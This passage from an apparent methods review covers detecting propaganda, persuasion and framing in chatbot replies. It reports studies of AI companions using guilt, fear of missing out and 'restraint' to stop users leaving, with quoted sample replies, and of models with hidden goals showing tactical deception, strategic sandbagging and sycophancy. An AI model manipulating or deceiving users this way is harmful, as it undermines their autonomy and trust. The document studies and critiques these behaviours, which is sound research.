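The newer models flagged too much and the older ones too little, so prompted models don't always over-flag. How much a model flags also depends on the prompt. GPT-4.1 made twice as many flags when it had to explain its answers.

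A developer can correct this with calibration, which uses labelled examples to adjust how readily the model chooses each label. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) took 46 English test sets from published papers, none about propaganda, and replaced each paper's model with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every possible answer to a question. On a selection of tasks where Jev did worse than the published model, calibration closed a median of 23% of the gap. If propaganda detection is similar, most of the gap there has other causes.

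### Annotators' conventions

Annotators follow rules that a short prompt leaves out. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups, even if the posts didn't call for violence. Jev applied the label in its literal sense and gave it to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the gold labels. Technique labels have similar conventions. The European guidelines tell annotators to label an appeal to fear even when a journalist is quoting it, and a model that uses the ordinary meaning of "appeal to fear" may leave the quotation unmarked.

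Using only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the published model on 12 of the 46 test sets. It did so on only 4 of the 38 where the published model had trained on the dataset's own labels, but on all 8 of the others. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to unstated conventions. A language model drafted these explanations and one of the researchers checked them, so the count of 18 is a judgement.

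Šuppa and Kopčan also tested the explanation by stating the conventions in the prompts. This raised scores by 2.5 points out of 100, whereas an automated search for better questions, with a simple classifier trained on the answers, raised them by 14.4. Unstated conventions therefore matter, but writing them down recovers only part of the loss. Other studies they cite found that Jev sometimes follows a label's name instead of its definition, as the annotators of European news did.

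### Noisy gold labels

Jose and Greenstadt suggest that some apparent false alarms may be techniques that the annotators missed. This is plausible, because in the 2019 corpus one of the two annotators often noticed a passage that the other had missed.

Techniques that the annotators missed can't explain the worst results, though. On exaggeration, one GPT-3.5 prompt had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.52, which means it produced almost nine flags per gold label. For all of those flags to be right, the annotators would have had to miss about eight exaggerations for each one they marked.

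Jose and Greenstadt didn't have anyone recheck the model's flags. A developer could ask new annotators to judge those flags, mixed with unmarked passages. If the annotators accept many flags that are missing from the gold labels, those labels are incomplete, and a trained classifier's lead may come partly from learning what the original annotators tended to overlook.

### Fine-tuning a language model

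A developer can also train the language model itself, usually with LoRA, a method that leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Kmainasi and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the Qwen model in their tests. The model scored 0.683 in English and 0.439 in Arabic before training, which added 5 points in English and 32 in Arabic.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 has had mixed results. When Creanga and colleagues asked it about whole articles, fine-tuning raised its F1 from 0.43 to 0.55. Jose and Greenstadt fine-tuned a separate GPT-3.5 model for each of their six techniques and got a macro-F1 of 0.11, compared with 0.12 for a zero-shot prompt. The fine-tuned models did better than the prompt on name calling, loaded language and doubt but scored zero on flag-waving and exaggeration.

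Šuppa and Kopčan give the best estimate of how many labels a developer needs. They trained on 500 examples and used another 376 to 1,000 to choose between versions. For each method, the table shows the median share of the gap it closed between Jev's zero-shot score and the published model's score.

| Method | Share of gap closed | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Better questions for Jev, with calibration | 72% | $1.66 |
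| Training RoBERTa or DeBERTa | 59% | 0.37 hours on a graphics processor |
| LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 1.03 hours on a graphics processor |

For most developers, annotation will cost far more than computing. These results may be too optimistic for rare techniques, since 500 randomly chosen sentences may contain only a handful of examples. Labels from a stronger model don't fully replace human ones. When Kmainasi and colleagues trained their model on GPT-5's output, it did worse than the version trained on the human labels.

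### Models that give a reason

A reason can help a reader decide whether to trust a flag, but it doesn't necessarily show how the model chose the label. Kmainasi and colleagues trained their model on explanations that an OpenAI model had written after seeing the gold labels. This training teaches the model to justify a label, whether or not the justification influenced the choice.

The system in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) writes out its reasoning first, then derives the technique and span from it. But in Jose and Greenstadt's tests, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's macro-F1 from 0.12 to 0.08 and made no difference for GPT-4 or Claude. Creanga and colleagues call one of their prompts "chain-of-thought", but it asks for each technique before the explanation, so their results don't show whether reasoning first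 helps.

People often rate machine-written explanations highly. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), a paper on memes, GPT-4o's explanations scored about 4 out of 5 on qualities such as clarity and plausibility. A detector will also write plausible explanations for its false flags. A developer should therefore show people both correct and false flags, with and without explanations, and measure whether the explanations help them tell which flags are correct.

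## Choosing labels for conversation

Trained classifiers and prompted models both need a list of techniques, and the lists described so far came from speeches, news and memes. A chatbot converses with one person and can ask questions, use the answers and respond when the user tries to leave. Researchers have written several lists for conversations, and few of the labels on these lists closely match any of the 23 news techniques.

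### Persuasion with a known goal

In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired online workers and asked one in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. They collected 1,017 conversations of about ten turns each and labelled the persuader's sentences in 300 of them, using a set of ten persuasion strategies.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Example from the corpus |
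|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons or evidence | "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today." |
| Emotion appeal | Tells a story or evokes empathy, anger or guilt | "This should make you mad and want to help." |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record or an outside source | "And the charity is highly rated" |
| Foot-in-the-door | Makes a small request, then a larger one | "And sometimes even a small help is a lot" |
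| Self-modelling | Offers to donate too | "I will match your donation." |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or being helped | "I like to give a little money to charity each month." |
| Donation information | Explains how to donate | "Your donation will be directly deducted from your task payment." |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the listener knows the charity | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" |
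| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the listener's opinion | "What do you think of the charity?" |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the listener's life | "Do you have kids?" |

Credibility appeal is close to appeal to authority in the news lists, and emotion appeal overlaps with appeal to fear. The three kinds of question have no counterpart in those lists. A question like "Do you have kids?" isn't an argument, but the persuader can use the answer to choose which argument to try next.

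Unlike a news article, these conversations have a speaker whose goal is known, a listener who answers, and an outcome that researchers can measure. The researchers assigned the speaker's goal, whereas news annotators have to guess what a writer wanted. After each conversation, both people privately entered how much they would give, and 54% of the listeners donated. The transcript alone would have been a poor guide to what listeners gave. Of 236 listeners who agreed during the conversation to donate, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised.

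Some strategies also extend over several messages, which is a problem for annotators who label one sentence at a time. In an example from the paper, the persuader first asks for "some small percentage" of the listener's pay and later suggests the full $0.30. This is foot-in-the-door by the paper's definition, but the annotators labelled the two sentences as a donation request and self-modelling. They applied the foot-in-the-door label to a later remark that small amounts can mean a lot in poor countries. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to recognise talk of small sums and miss cases where a small request is followed by a larger one.

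Four research assistants tested the list. They labelled ten conversations, discussed their disagreements and then practised on five more, where Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.70 for every category. The rarest strategy occurs 91 times in 300 conversations, so its alpha is probably based on one or two cases in those five. The assistants then labelled the remaining conversations separately, and the reported agreement doesn't cover those.

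The best classifier had an accuracy of 74.8% and a macro-F1 of 0.596. Wang and colleagues compare this accuracy with 18.1% for always giving the most common label. That baseline is too low, because 1,737 of the 4,313 labels are "no strategy", so always giving that label would reach 40%. The classifier often mistook personal stories for emotion appeals, and foot-in-the-door for logical appeals. Adding the listener's previous message raised macro-F1 only from 0.590 to 0.593. The researchers suspect that their model extracted too little from the message. Alternatively, the annotators may have relied mostly on the wording of each sentence, which would leave little for the context to add.

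Only one of the ten strategies, donation information, had a significant link with whether the listener donated, and this is weak evidence that it works. If none of the strategies had any effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The link could also arise because people who already wanted to donate asked how to do it, as Wang and colleagues point out. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that assigns the strategies at random.

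### Keeping a user in the chat

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how chatbots try to stop users leaving. The researchers began with six apps that offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or wellness coach. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They read the 1,200 replies, grouped the manipulative ones into six tactics and coded every reply with that list.

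In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used at least one tactic, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellness and had none, which brings the rate across all six apps to 31%. The paper's summary gives a rate of 37% for 1,200 "real farewells", but that figure leaves out Flourish, and the goodbyes didn't come from real users.

The two coders agreed very closely, with an alpha of at least 0.91 for every app. Both were authors who had developed the categories from these same replies, so their agreement doesn't show that other people could apply the list as consistently. The list would need a test with new coders and new apps.

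In the experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The bot replied with an ordinary farewell or one of five tactics, chosen at random. The table combines the experiment's results with the count from the apps.

| Tactic | Reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | | 0.23 |
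| Premature exit | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?", followed by a complaint about getting no answer | 20% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 |
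| Physical or coercive restraint | The bot grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | Not tested |

(The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.)

The reply with the plainest wording kept people longest, and the most emotional one had the smallest effect of the five. A detector for loaded language might flag "I exist solely for you" but would not flag "I want to say one more thing". The experiment used only one reply per tactic, so another emotional plea might have worked better. Promising to say something also invites the question "What is it?" Still, the result shows emotive wording can be a poor guide to how strongly a reply influences someone.

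The same plain sentence can also be helpful, as when a travel assistant answers a goodbye with "Before you go, one more thing: your ticket isn't confirmed until you pay." An annotator needs to see the user's goodbye to recognise the tactic, and what comes next to judge whether it's manipulative.

### Lists drawn from incentives and earlier research

A developer can also write a list of labels before reading any replies, by asking what a chatbot's owner would gain from manipulating users. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this in *DarkBench*, starting from the subscription business model. They experimented with nine categories and kept six. They adapted three of these from research on dark patterns, which are features of an app or website that steer users against their own intentions, and added the other three for chatbots.

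DarkBench used 660 prompts designed to provoke the six behaviours in 14 models. Three models labelled the replies, and people labelled 1,680 examples as a check. Cohen's kappa between the people and the labelling models was 0.90 to 0.98 for harmful generation (producing dangerous content on request), but only 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking (changing the meaning of a text the user asked the model to rephrase). For sycophancy, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.73, depending on the labelling model. The labels are therefore most reliable for harmful generation, which has little to do with persuading the user.

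Annotators applying the user retention label can't separate comfort from an attempt to keep the user online. The label covers chatbots' attempts to foster a sense of friendship, and one prompt comes from a user who has had a terrible day, has nobody to talk to and says they "could really use a friend". A kind answer could count as a dark pattern even if it also encouraged the user to call a relative.

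The longest of the chatbot lists is in *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which drew 15 strategies from earlier research on lying, gaslighting, flattery and bluffing in games. *CogManip* tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as a consumer choice or a career decision. In each four-turn conversation, the model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and GPT-4o played the user. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored each strategy from 0 to 10. This judge could also read the tested model's reasoning, which the user did not see.

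People scored 1,680 of the conversations, and their total scores correlated with the judge's at 0.459. This shows some agreement about how manipulative a conversation was overall, but none of the 15 labels was checked separately. The judge's instructions also encouraged high scores, because zeros were not to be given lightly and even one extra sentence of empathy could count as manipulation.

Two of the most common strategies are tactical deception, which means appearing to share the user's goals while pursuing another, and strategic sandbagging, which means posing as neutral or less capable while steering the user. Both follow almost automatically from the set-up, because a model that has a hidden goal and instructions never to mention it will tend to behave in these ways.

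Another test gives more reason to doubt these two labels. Yue and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, and its scores for both strategies went up. They suggest that the model had merely begun to express itself more cautiously. If so, the judge was mistaking real neutrality for pretended neutrality. Across all the models, simulated users kept their own judgement better where strategic sandbagging scored higher, the opposite of what we would expect if that label identified manipulation.

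Two other strategies, persisting in an error and denying what the user remembers, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations. The researchers attribute this to safety training. But a model can only persist in an error after a user has pointed it out, and the simulated users may rarely have done so.

### Overlap with the news techniques

The table compares all 27 tactics with the 23 news techniques. A direct match means an annotator using the news list would normally mark a passage containing the tactic for much the same reason. A partial match means the news list covers only some cases of the tactic or only its wording. These ratings are judgements based on the published definitions, and another reader might rate a few tactics one level higher or lower.

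| List | Tactic | What the chatbot does | Closest news technique | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | | None |
| | Emotional neglect | Claims that leaving will hurt it | Loaded language | Partial |
| | Emotional pressure to respond | Demands an answer before the user goes | | None |
| | Fear of missing out | Offers a reason to stay | | None |
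| | Physical or coercive restraint | Acts as if the user needs permission to go | | None |
| | Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | | None |
| Kran and colleagues | Brand bias | Favours its maker's products | Exaggeration; casting doubt on rivals | Partial |
| | User retention | Tries to become the user's friend | | None |
| | Sycophancy | Reinforces the user's beliefs dishonestly | | None |
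| | Anthropomorphisation | Presents itself as a person | | None |
| | Harmful generation | Produces dangerous content | | None |
| | Sneaking | Changes the meaning of the user's text | Straw man | Partial |
| Yue and colleagues | Fabrication | Invents facts or data | | None |
| | Authority faking | Invents or inflates an authority | Appeal to authority | Direct |
| | Doubling down | Defends an error the user has pointed out | Red herring | Partial |
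| | Fact denial | Denies what the user remembers | Casting doubt | Partial |
| | Obfuscation | Avoids a clear answer about a risk | Obfuscation | Direct |
| | Perspectival subversion | Blames a problem on the user's character | Questioning the reputation | Partial |
| | Sycophancy in answers | Agrees with a judgement it knows is wrong | | None |
| | Sycophancy in feedback | Wins trust with flattery or excessive empathy | Labelling, if the label is flattering | Partial |
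| | False urgency | Invents a deadline or shortage | Appeal to time | Direct |
| | Dependency | Suggests that only it can help | | None |
| | Emotional blackmail | Threatens terrible consequences or rejection | Appeal to fear | Partial |
| | Bluffing | Overstates its abilities or certainty | Exaggeration | Direct |
| | Feint and bait | Concedes a minor point to hide its real aim | Red herring | Partial |
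| | Tactical deception | Pretends to share the user's goals | | None |
| | Strategic sandbagging | Poses as neutral while steering | | None |

Four tactics match a label directly, nine match one partially and fourteen match none. The direct matches are mostly claims that could also appear in an article or advertisement, such as "experts agree" or "this offer ends tonight". Tactics that depend on the relationship between chatbot and user rarely match. For example, if a chatbot says it will be hurt if the user leaves, the nearest label is appeal to pity, which the organisers of the Slavic competition added to the 23 labels.

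Even labels that match directly don't cover exactly the same cases. A detector trained on the news label for appeal to authority would flag citations of both real experts and made-up studies, but the chatbot list includes only the made-up studies.

None of the three chatbot lists has a separate label for using a person's disclosures against them, so the airline assistant that used a customer's tight budget to promote a voucher over a larger refund would be hard to classify. The omission is surprising in Yue and colleagues' list, because they gave every model a description of the user's weaknesses.

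### When the persuasion is mostly reasoning

Chatbots also seem to rely less on emotion than people do. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) used 40 questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of how things work. The study simulated conversations about them with five models, without asking the models to persuade, and compared the replies with the most popular human comments on the same posts. A model labelled both using a list of 40 persuasion techniques.

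| | Chatbot replies | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number labelled | 7,657 | 372 |
| At least one technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |

Chatbots also cited evidence more often than people did, by 11 percentage points. People appealed to negative emotions more often, by 10 points, and cited non-experts' experiences more often, by 8 points. Only the human comments contained threats. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, logical appeals rose further, to 77.4%.

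The exact percentages are uncertain. The labelling model gave each reply up to three labels, and in a test on chatbot replies, only 58% of its labels matched a label from at least one of two human annotators. A long chatbot reply also has room for more techniques than a short comment, and people writing for a forum may argue differently from people advising someone in private. The gap in logical appeals is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but they could easily account for the smaller differences.

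The audit also doesn't show that manipulative chatbots avoid emotion, because the models in it had no hidden goal. In the study by Yue and colleagues, the models did have one, and flattery and excessive empathy were among the most common strategies. The two studies used different lists and judges, so comparing them can't show how much difference a hidden goal makes. A developer should expect persuasion both with and without emotional appeals.

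A list of labels built around emotive wording would still be a poor fit for ordinary replies. A detector trained on the 2019 news corpus has mostly learned to detect insults and charged words, so it would find little to flag in a calm, well-organised argument for the wrong product. It might also flag the wrong conversations, because warm replies to distressed people are the ones most likely to contain emotional words. In the mental-health conversations, 53% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 20% overall.

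The news lists include faulty reasoning, such as false dilemmas, straw men and causal oversimplification. But these techniques are rare in the news corpus, and trained systems are poor at identifying most of them. News data are therefore least useful for detecting this kind of persuasion, which is the kind chatbots use most.

Adding "logical appeal" to the list wouldn't solve this. One example of logical appeal in the labelling model's instructions is an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings. By that standard, more than two-thirds of the replies in the audit would get a flag, including many of the most useful ones, so the flag wouldn't help users recognize manipulation.

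### Writing labels that annotators can apply

A label for reasoning has to name what is wrong with the reasoning. One candidate is card stacking, since a reply can be logical and calm but still mislead because of what it leaves out. An annotator can apply this label only if they know the missing facts.

Each label should therefore state what the annotator needs to see besides the reply. A list for a shop's assistant might include the following.

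| Label | Mark it when | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt at leaving | The reply makes the user feel bad about ending the conversation or cancelling | The user's previous message |
| Disclosure used against the user | The reply cites something the user revealed as a reason to choose an option that is worse for them | The whole conversation and the terms of each option |
| Selective facts | The reply leaves out a fact that would probably change the user's choice | The product's terms |
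| False urgency | The reply gives a deadline or shortage that doesn't exist | The shop's offers and stock on that day |
| Hidden steering | The reply favours an option because of an instruction the user can't see | The operator's instructions |

The last column also shows who can use each label. A browser extension can read the conversation, so it could look for guilt at leaving, but it usually can't read the operator's instructions, so labelling a reply "hidden steering" would be a guess. The shop, or an outside auditor with access to the shop's records, could apply all five labels.

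The developer should then give the definitions to people who didn't write them and measure agreement on each label, using new conversations that include honest replies with truthful deadlines, warm goodbyes and recommendations that suit the user's budget. If annotators apply a label to the honest replies as often as to the manipulative versions, the label still describes a style of writing rather than manipulation.

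## Detecting how an issue is framed

A reply can be accurate, calm and free of every technique on the news lists and still steer its reader through what it covers. Communication researchers call this framing. *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) uses Robert Entman's 1993 definition, in which a writer frames an issue by selecting parts of it and making them more salient, or noticeable, than the rest. This selection can promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is in the wrong or what to do about it.

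Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the country should give more visas to foreign farm workers.

| Frame | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Economic | "Farms left part of last year's crop unpicked because they couldn't hire enough people. More visas would help them harvest it." |
| Security | "Visa holders give fingerprints and pass a criminal record check. More visas would mean the authorities know who more of the workers are." |
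| Fairness | "Visa holders can work only for the farm that sponsored them, so they find it hard to complain about pay. More visas would put more people in that position." |

All three answers could be true at once, and none contains a loaded word. But a user who reads only the first will think about harvests, and one who reads only the third will think about workers' rights.

The frame doesn't show which side a text is on. An opponent of the visas could also use the economic frame by arguing that more workers would hold down farm wages. Card and colleagues make a similar point about same-sex marriage, saying that supporters and opponents may both try to control whether people see it as a political, legal or ethical issue.

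### The Media Frames Corpus

Earlier researchers usually wrote a new list of frames for each issue, which made it hard to compare issues. Card and colleagues used 15 general frames that fit any issue. Some cover money and means (economic, capacity and resources) or right and wrong (morality, fairness, legality, crime). Others cover people's lives (health and safety, security, cultural identity, quality of life) or politics (public opinion, party politics, foreign relations). Policy prescription covers proposals for solving a problem, and "other" takes whatever is left.

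Nineteen undergraduates applied this list to American newspaper articles, including about 5,500 on immigration, 4,100 on smoking and 6,300 on same-sex marriage. For each article, they marked every frame they found, highlighted the words that suggested it and chose one primary frame.

The annotators agreed poorly about which words to highlight. Krippendorff's alpha for spans ranged from 0.08 for same-sex marriage to 0.23 for smoking. This version of alpha heavily penalizes differences in boundaries, because it squares the length of any text that only one annotator marked. In one editorial, two annotators both highlighted a reference to the country's "cultural make-up", but one began 50 characters earlier, which added 2,500 to the measured disagreement.

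Agreement on the primary frame was much higher. It also improved on immigration articles between the first and third stages of the project, although only one annotator worked on both stages. By the third stage, the guidelines were more detailed and annotators received more feedback, but nobody ran a controlled test of either change.

Annotators still disagreed sometimes, even with practice. The same editorial says that critics of illegal immigration can make good arguments for stricter policies. One annotator labelled this passage policy prescription and another labelled it public opinion, and both labels are reasonable. Card and colleagues kept such differences in the data because they show that readers can interpret the same text differently.

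### Predicting the frames of an article

SemEval-2023 Task 3, which tested the detection of techniques in each paragraph, also had a subtask on framing. Systems had to identify which of 14 frames appeared in a whole article, using the corpus's list without "other". The organisers ranked them by micro-F1 in the same six training languages and three unseen ones. As with techniques, a lower score in an unseen language could be due to the articles, the language or both.

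Detecting frames should be easier than finding persuasion techniques. A system can miss most of the economic passages in an article and still label it correctly if it recognises one. It doesn't have to mark where each passage starts and ends, which is what human annotators agreed on least. Frames resemble topics, so words such as "tax", "wages" and "prices" are good clues to an economic frame, whereas no set of words identifies a straw man.

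Because frames resemble topics, a classifier can learn to recognize the topic instead of the frame. If most training articles about smoking have a health frame, it can learn to associate any mention of cigarettes with health and then mislabel an article about tobacco taxes. A developer can check for this by training on two issues and testing on a third. Similarly, testing a propaganda classifier on an outlet left out of its training data shows whether it has learned house style.

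A frame label means something different from a technique label, however accurate the classifier is. An article may contain no name calling, but an article about a policy has to discuss some aspect of that policy. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label 1,000 news articles with the same list of frames and found an average of 3.72 per article. A tool that warned readers about every frame would therefore flag almost every article.

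### Measuring imbalance

A developer can measure whether one set of texts uses a frame more often than another. Suppose two assistants each answer the visa question many times, and the security frame appears in 45% of one assistant's answers and 30% of the other's. Reliably detecting a difference of this size takes about 160 answers from each.

Errors in the detector make the difference between the two assistants look smaller. If it catches 80% of security frames and wrongly reports a security frame in 10% of the other answers, true shares of 45% and 30% will be measured as 41.5% and 31%. A fair comparison also requires the error rates to be the same for both assistants. If the detector mistakes one assistant's style for security framing, it will report a difference where none exists.

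The two sets should answer the same questions, because framing varies with topic. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) counted frames in replies from Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4. Morality dominated replies about blasphemy laws, fairness was prominent in those about LGBTQ rights, and capacity and resources appeared often in those about education. An assistant that received more questions about blasphemy would therefore look more moralising even if its behaviour had not changed.

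*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on questions with contested terms, which are words that signal a side, such as "death tax" for an inheritance tax. The models' stated positions moved towards the side whose terms the user used. On the study's scale, the average gap between the two wordings was 1.01 for gun control, 0.80 for climate and 0.28 for immigration. An auditor who collects real conversations may therefore be measuring the users' slant as well as the assistant's.

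### Comparing models with the public

An audit's result depends on what the auditor compares the replies with, even when the questions are the same. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on proposed US federal regulations. They had five language models comment on proposals from 558 of the same rulemaking files (dockets).

Commenters' frames varied strongly by group. Industry groups' claims were mainly economic (63%), law firms' were mainly legal (67%), and labour unions' most common frame was safety (39%). Some of this variation reflects the rules each group chose to comment on. Spangher and colleagues measured the differences with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups use frames in the same proportions. It averaged 0.18 between groups commenting on the same docket and 0.42 across dockets. Part of the 0.18 would arise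 by chance, since groups with as few as five claims in a docket were included.

The researchers report that three quarters of union claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. The union figure is nearly double the 39% for the whole dataset, so it probably comes from a different selection of claims. In the whole dataset, no group except the unions used the safety frame in more than 2.3% of its claims. The models therefore seem to neglect safety when compared with unions, but would seem to overemphasise it when compared with industry, government or individual citizens.

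The imbalance is clearer when claims are counted by type of argument. Procedural arguments made up 60.3% of GPT-5 mini's claims, compared with 15.7% of people's. Arguments from values made up 4.5% of the model's claims and 26.6% of people's, and arguments from experience made up 0.8% and 5.8%. An agency that relied on comments like the model's would hear much less about how a rule affects people's lives.

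Language models did the labelling. People checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps in the process and found 95% correct overall, but that average doesn't show how accurate the frame labels were on text written by models.

### Framing in news summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, checked their labels on machine-written text more directly. They studied 15,499 BBC article summaries written by 27 systems, from small summarisers such as BART to GPT-4 and Claude. They asked only whether each summary was framed, meaning that it presented the article through an identifiable interpretation, and did not name the frame.

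This idea of framing is narrower than that of Card and colleagues, who see framing even in apparently neutral language. It also overlaps with persuasion techniques. In one example, the human summary reports that a study found donkey and buffalo meat in South African burgers, while the system's summary refers to a growing "scandal". A detector of loaded language might also catch the word "scandal".

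Three GPT models voted on each summary. An expert in framing labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert on uncertain cases, and Cohen's kappa between the expert labels and the vote was 0.616. The experts considered 77.8% of the summaries that the models called framed to be framed, and 16.3% of the others. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the rates:

corrected rate = 0.778 × share called framed + 0.163 × share called not framed

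If the models label 60% of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is 53%. Human summaries of political news were also framed about 53% of the time, and nearly all the more capable systems exceeded that rate. For health and science, the human rate was 31%, and many of the larger systems exceeded that too.

The correction assumes that the voting models make the same errors on every system's summaries and on human ones, although all 320 expert labels were for machine-written summaries. If the voting models are more likely to miss framing in human prose, the human rates are too low. Checking a few hundred human summaries would show whether they are. Length may also explain some of the gap. Framed texts averaged 147 words and the others 83, though the correlation with length was weak (0.19).

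### Frames and techniques in the same conversations

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared frames and techniques directly. In the experiment, 299 Americans acted as a mayor and divided money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each person discussed their budget with a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5.

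GPT-4 then labelled the conversations twice, once with the 2023 European list of techniques and once with the frames from the Media Frames Corpus. The conservative, liberal and neutral assistants differed significantly in their frames (p ≤ 0.001) but not in their techniques (p = 0.07). The conservative assistant differed most from the neutral one on security, health and safety, and policy prescription, and the liberal assistant on fairness and economics. A technique detector would have had trouble telling the biased assistants from the neutral one.

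A p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that the techniques were the same. The frames also overlap with the budget items. An assistant that recommends more money for public safety will almost inevitably talk about safety, so the frame labels may partly reflect what each version recommended rather than how it argued. People checked 5% of the labels and found 95% of the frame labels correct, but if they checked whole conversations, they checked only about 15.

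In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claim to have isolated the effect of framing. The 336 participants rated their support for US defence spending on an eight-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot. Support fell by 0.44 points with a chatbot arguing for cuts, fell by 0.25 with a neutral one and rose by 0.18 with one arguing for increases. Only the rise differed significantly from the change with the neutral chatbot.

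But both partisan chatbots had instructions to persuade the user, and the neutral one had instructions not to, so the study can't separate framing from persuasion in general. The partisan chatbots also both had instructions to argue from fiscal conservatism, so a detector could correctly give their replies the same economic label even though they pushed people in opposite directions.

### Whether a one-sided frame is manipulation

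The argument for treating selective framing as manipulation is that it can mislead a reader as much as a false statement can, even though a fact-check would find no error. If an operator tells an assistant to discuss only the monthly price of a loan, every sentence may be correct and the customer may still never think about the total cost. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) applies Entman's theory to this kind of undisclosed steering. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) counts cherry-picked facts, missing context and a focus on one side's successes as forms of political bias in replies. Noticing the slant may not protect people. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, about 54% of those who used a biased assistant recognised the bias, and the researchers found no sign that it influenced them less, though the groups were small and not randomly assigned.

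However, every useful answer leaves out most aspects of an issue. A user who asks what a policy would cost wants an economic answer, and one who asks about asbestos in a school should hear about health first. An assistant that covered all 14 frames every time would make the relevant ones harder to find. It would also be odd to accuse an assistant of manipulation for adopting the frame of the user's own question.

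The objection is a good reason not to flag a reply just because it uses one frame, but it doesn't excuse the loan assistant, whose operator chose the frame to keep the customer from considering something important. An auditor can test for this by asking the assistant the same questions with and without the operator's instructions. If the share of answers that mention total cost falls from 80% without the instructions to 10% with them, the instructions caused the drop, and the auditor can ask the operator to justify it.

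Judging a single reply is harder because the detector has to know what is missing. The same difficulty kept card stacking off the news lists. *MABPD* (2026) tested a detector of bias in news, and omission accounted for 46% of the detector's failures. A chat tool could still describe the frame without accusing anyone. For example, it could display "This answer discusses only the monthly price," which a user can check and use to decide what to ask next.

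## Running news-trained detectors on machine-written propaganda

The detectors described so far learned from text that people wrote, but an assistant's replies come from a language model, whose persuasive wording may differ. In the most direct test of whether such detectors work on machine-written text, Jose and colleagues ran their two news-trained detectors on articles written by three language models. One detector looks for propaganda in whole articles, and the other looks for six techniques in individual sentences.

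### Propaganda on request

The researchers extracted the main claim from each of 1,000 QProp articles and had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 write new articles from these claims. They used two prompts, one for propaganda with an extreme position, an urgent tone and no opposing views, and one for balanced reporting without emotional language.

| Model | Propaganda prompt: share classed as propaganda | Neutral prompt: share classed as propaganda |
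|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

Three annotators then labelled 200 of Llama's articles without seeing the detector's labels. One read all 200 and the other two read 100 each. The detector had left 115 unflagged. The first annotator flagged none of those 115, and the other two flagged only 2. The detector therefore missed very little, so the 77% for Llama probably means that Llama often wrote something milder than the prompt asked for.

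The false alarms are harder to interpret because the annotators disagreed about them. The first annotator rejected 13 of the detector's 85 flags, while the other two rejected only 3. If the sample had the same mix as the full set, roughly 15 of the flagged articles came from the neutral prompt. Most of those flags could be false alarms by the first annotator's standard, but by the other two annotators' standard most were right, and Llama had written propaganda despite its instructions. It is plausible that Llama did so, because many of the claims it had to report came from propaganda articles.

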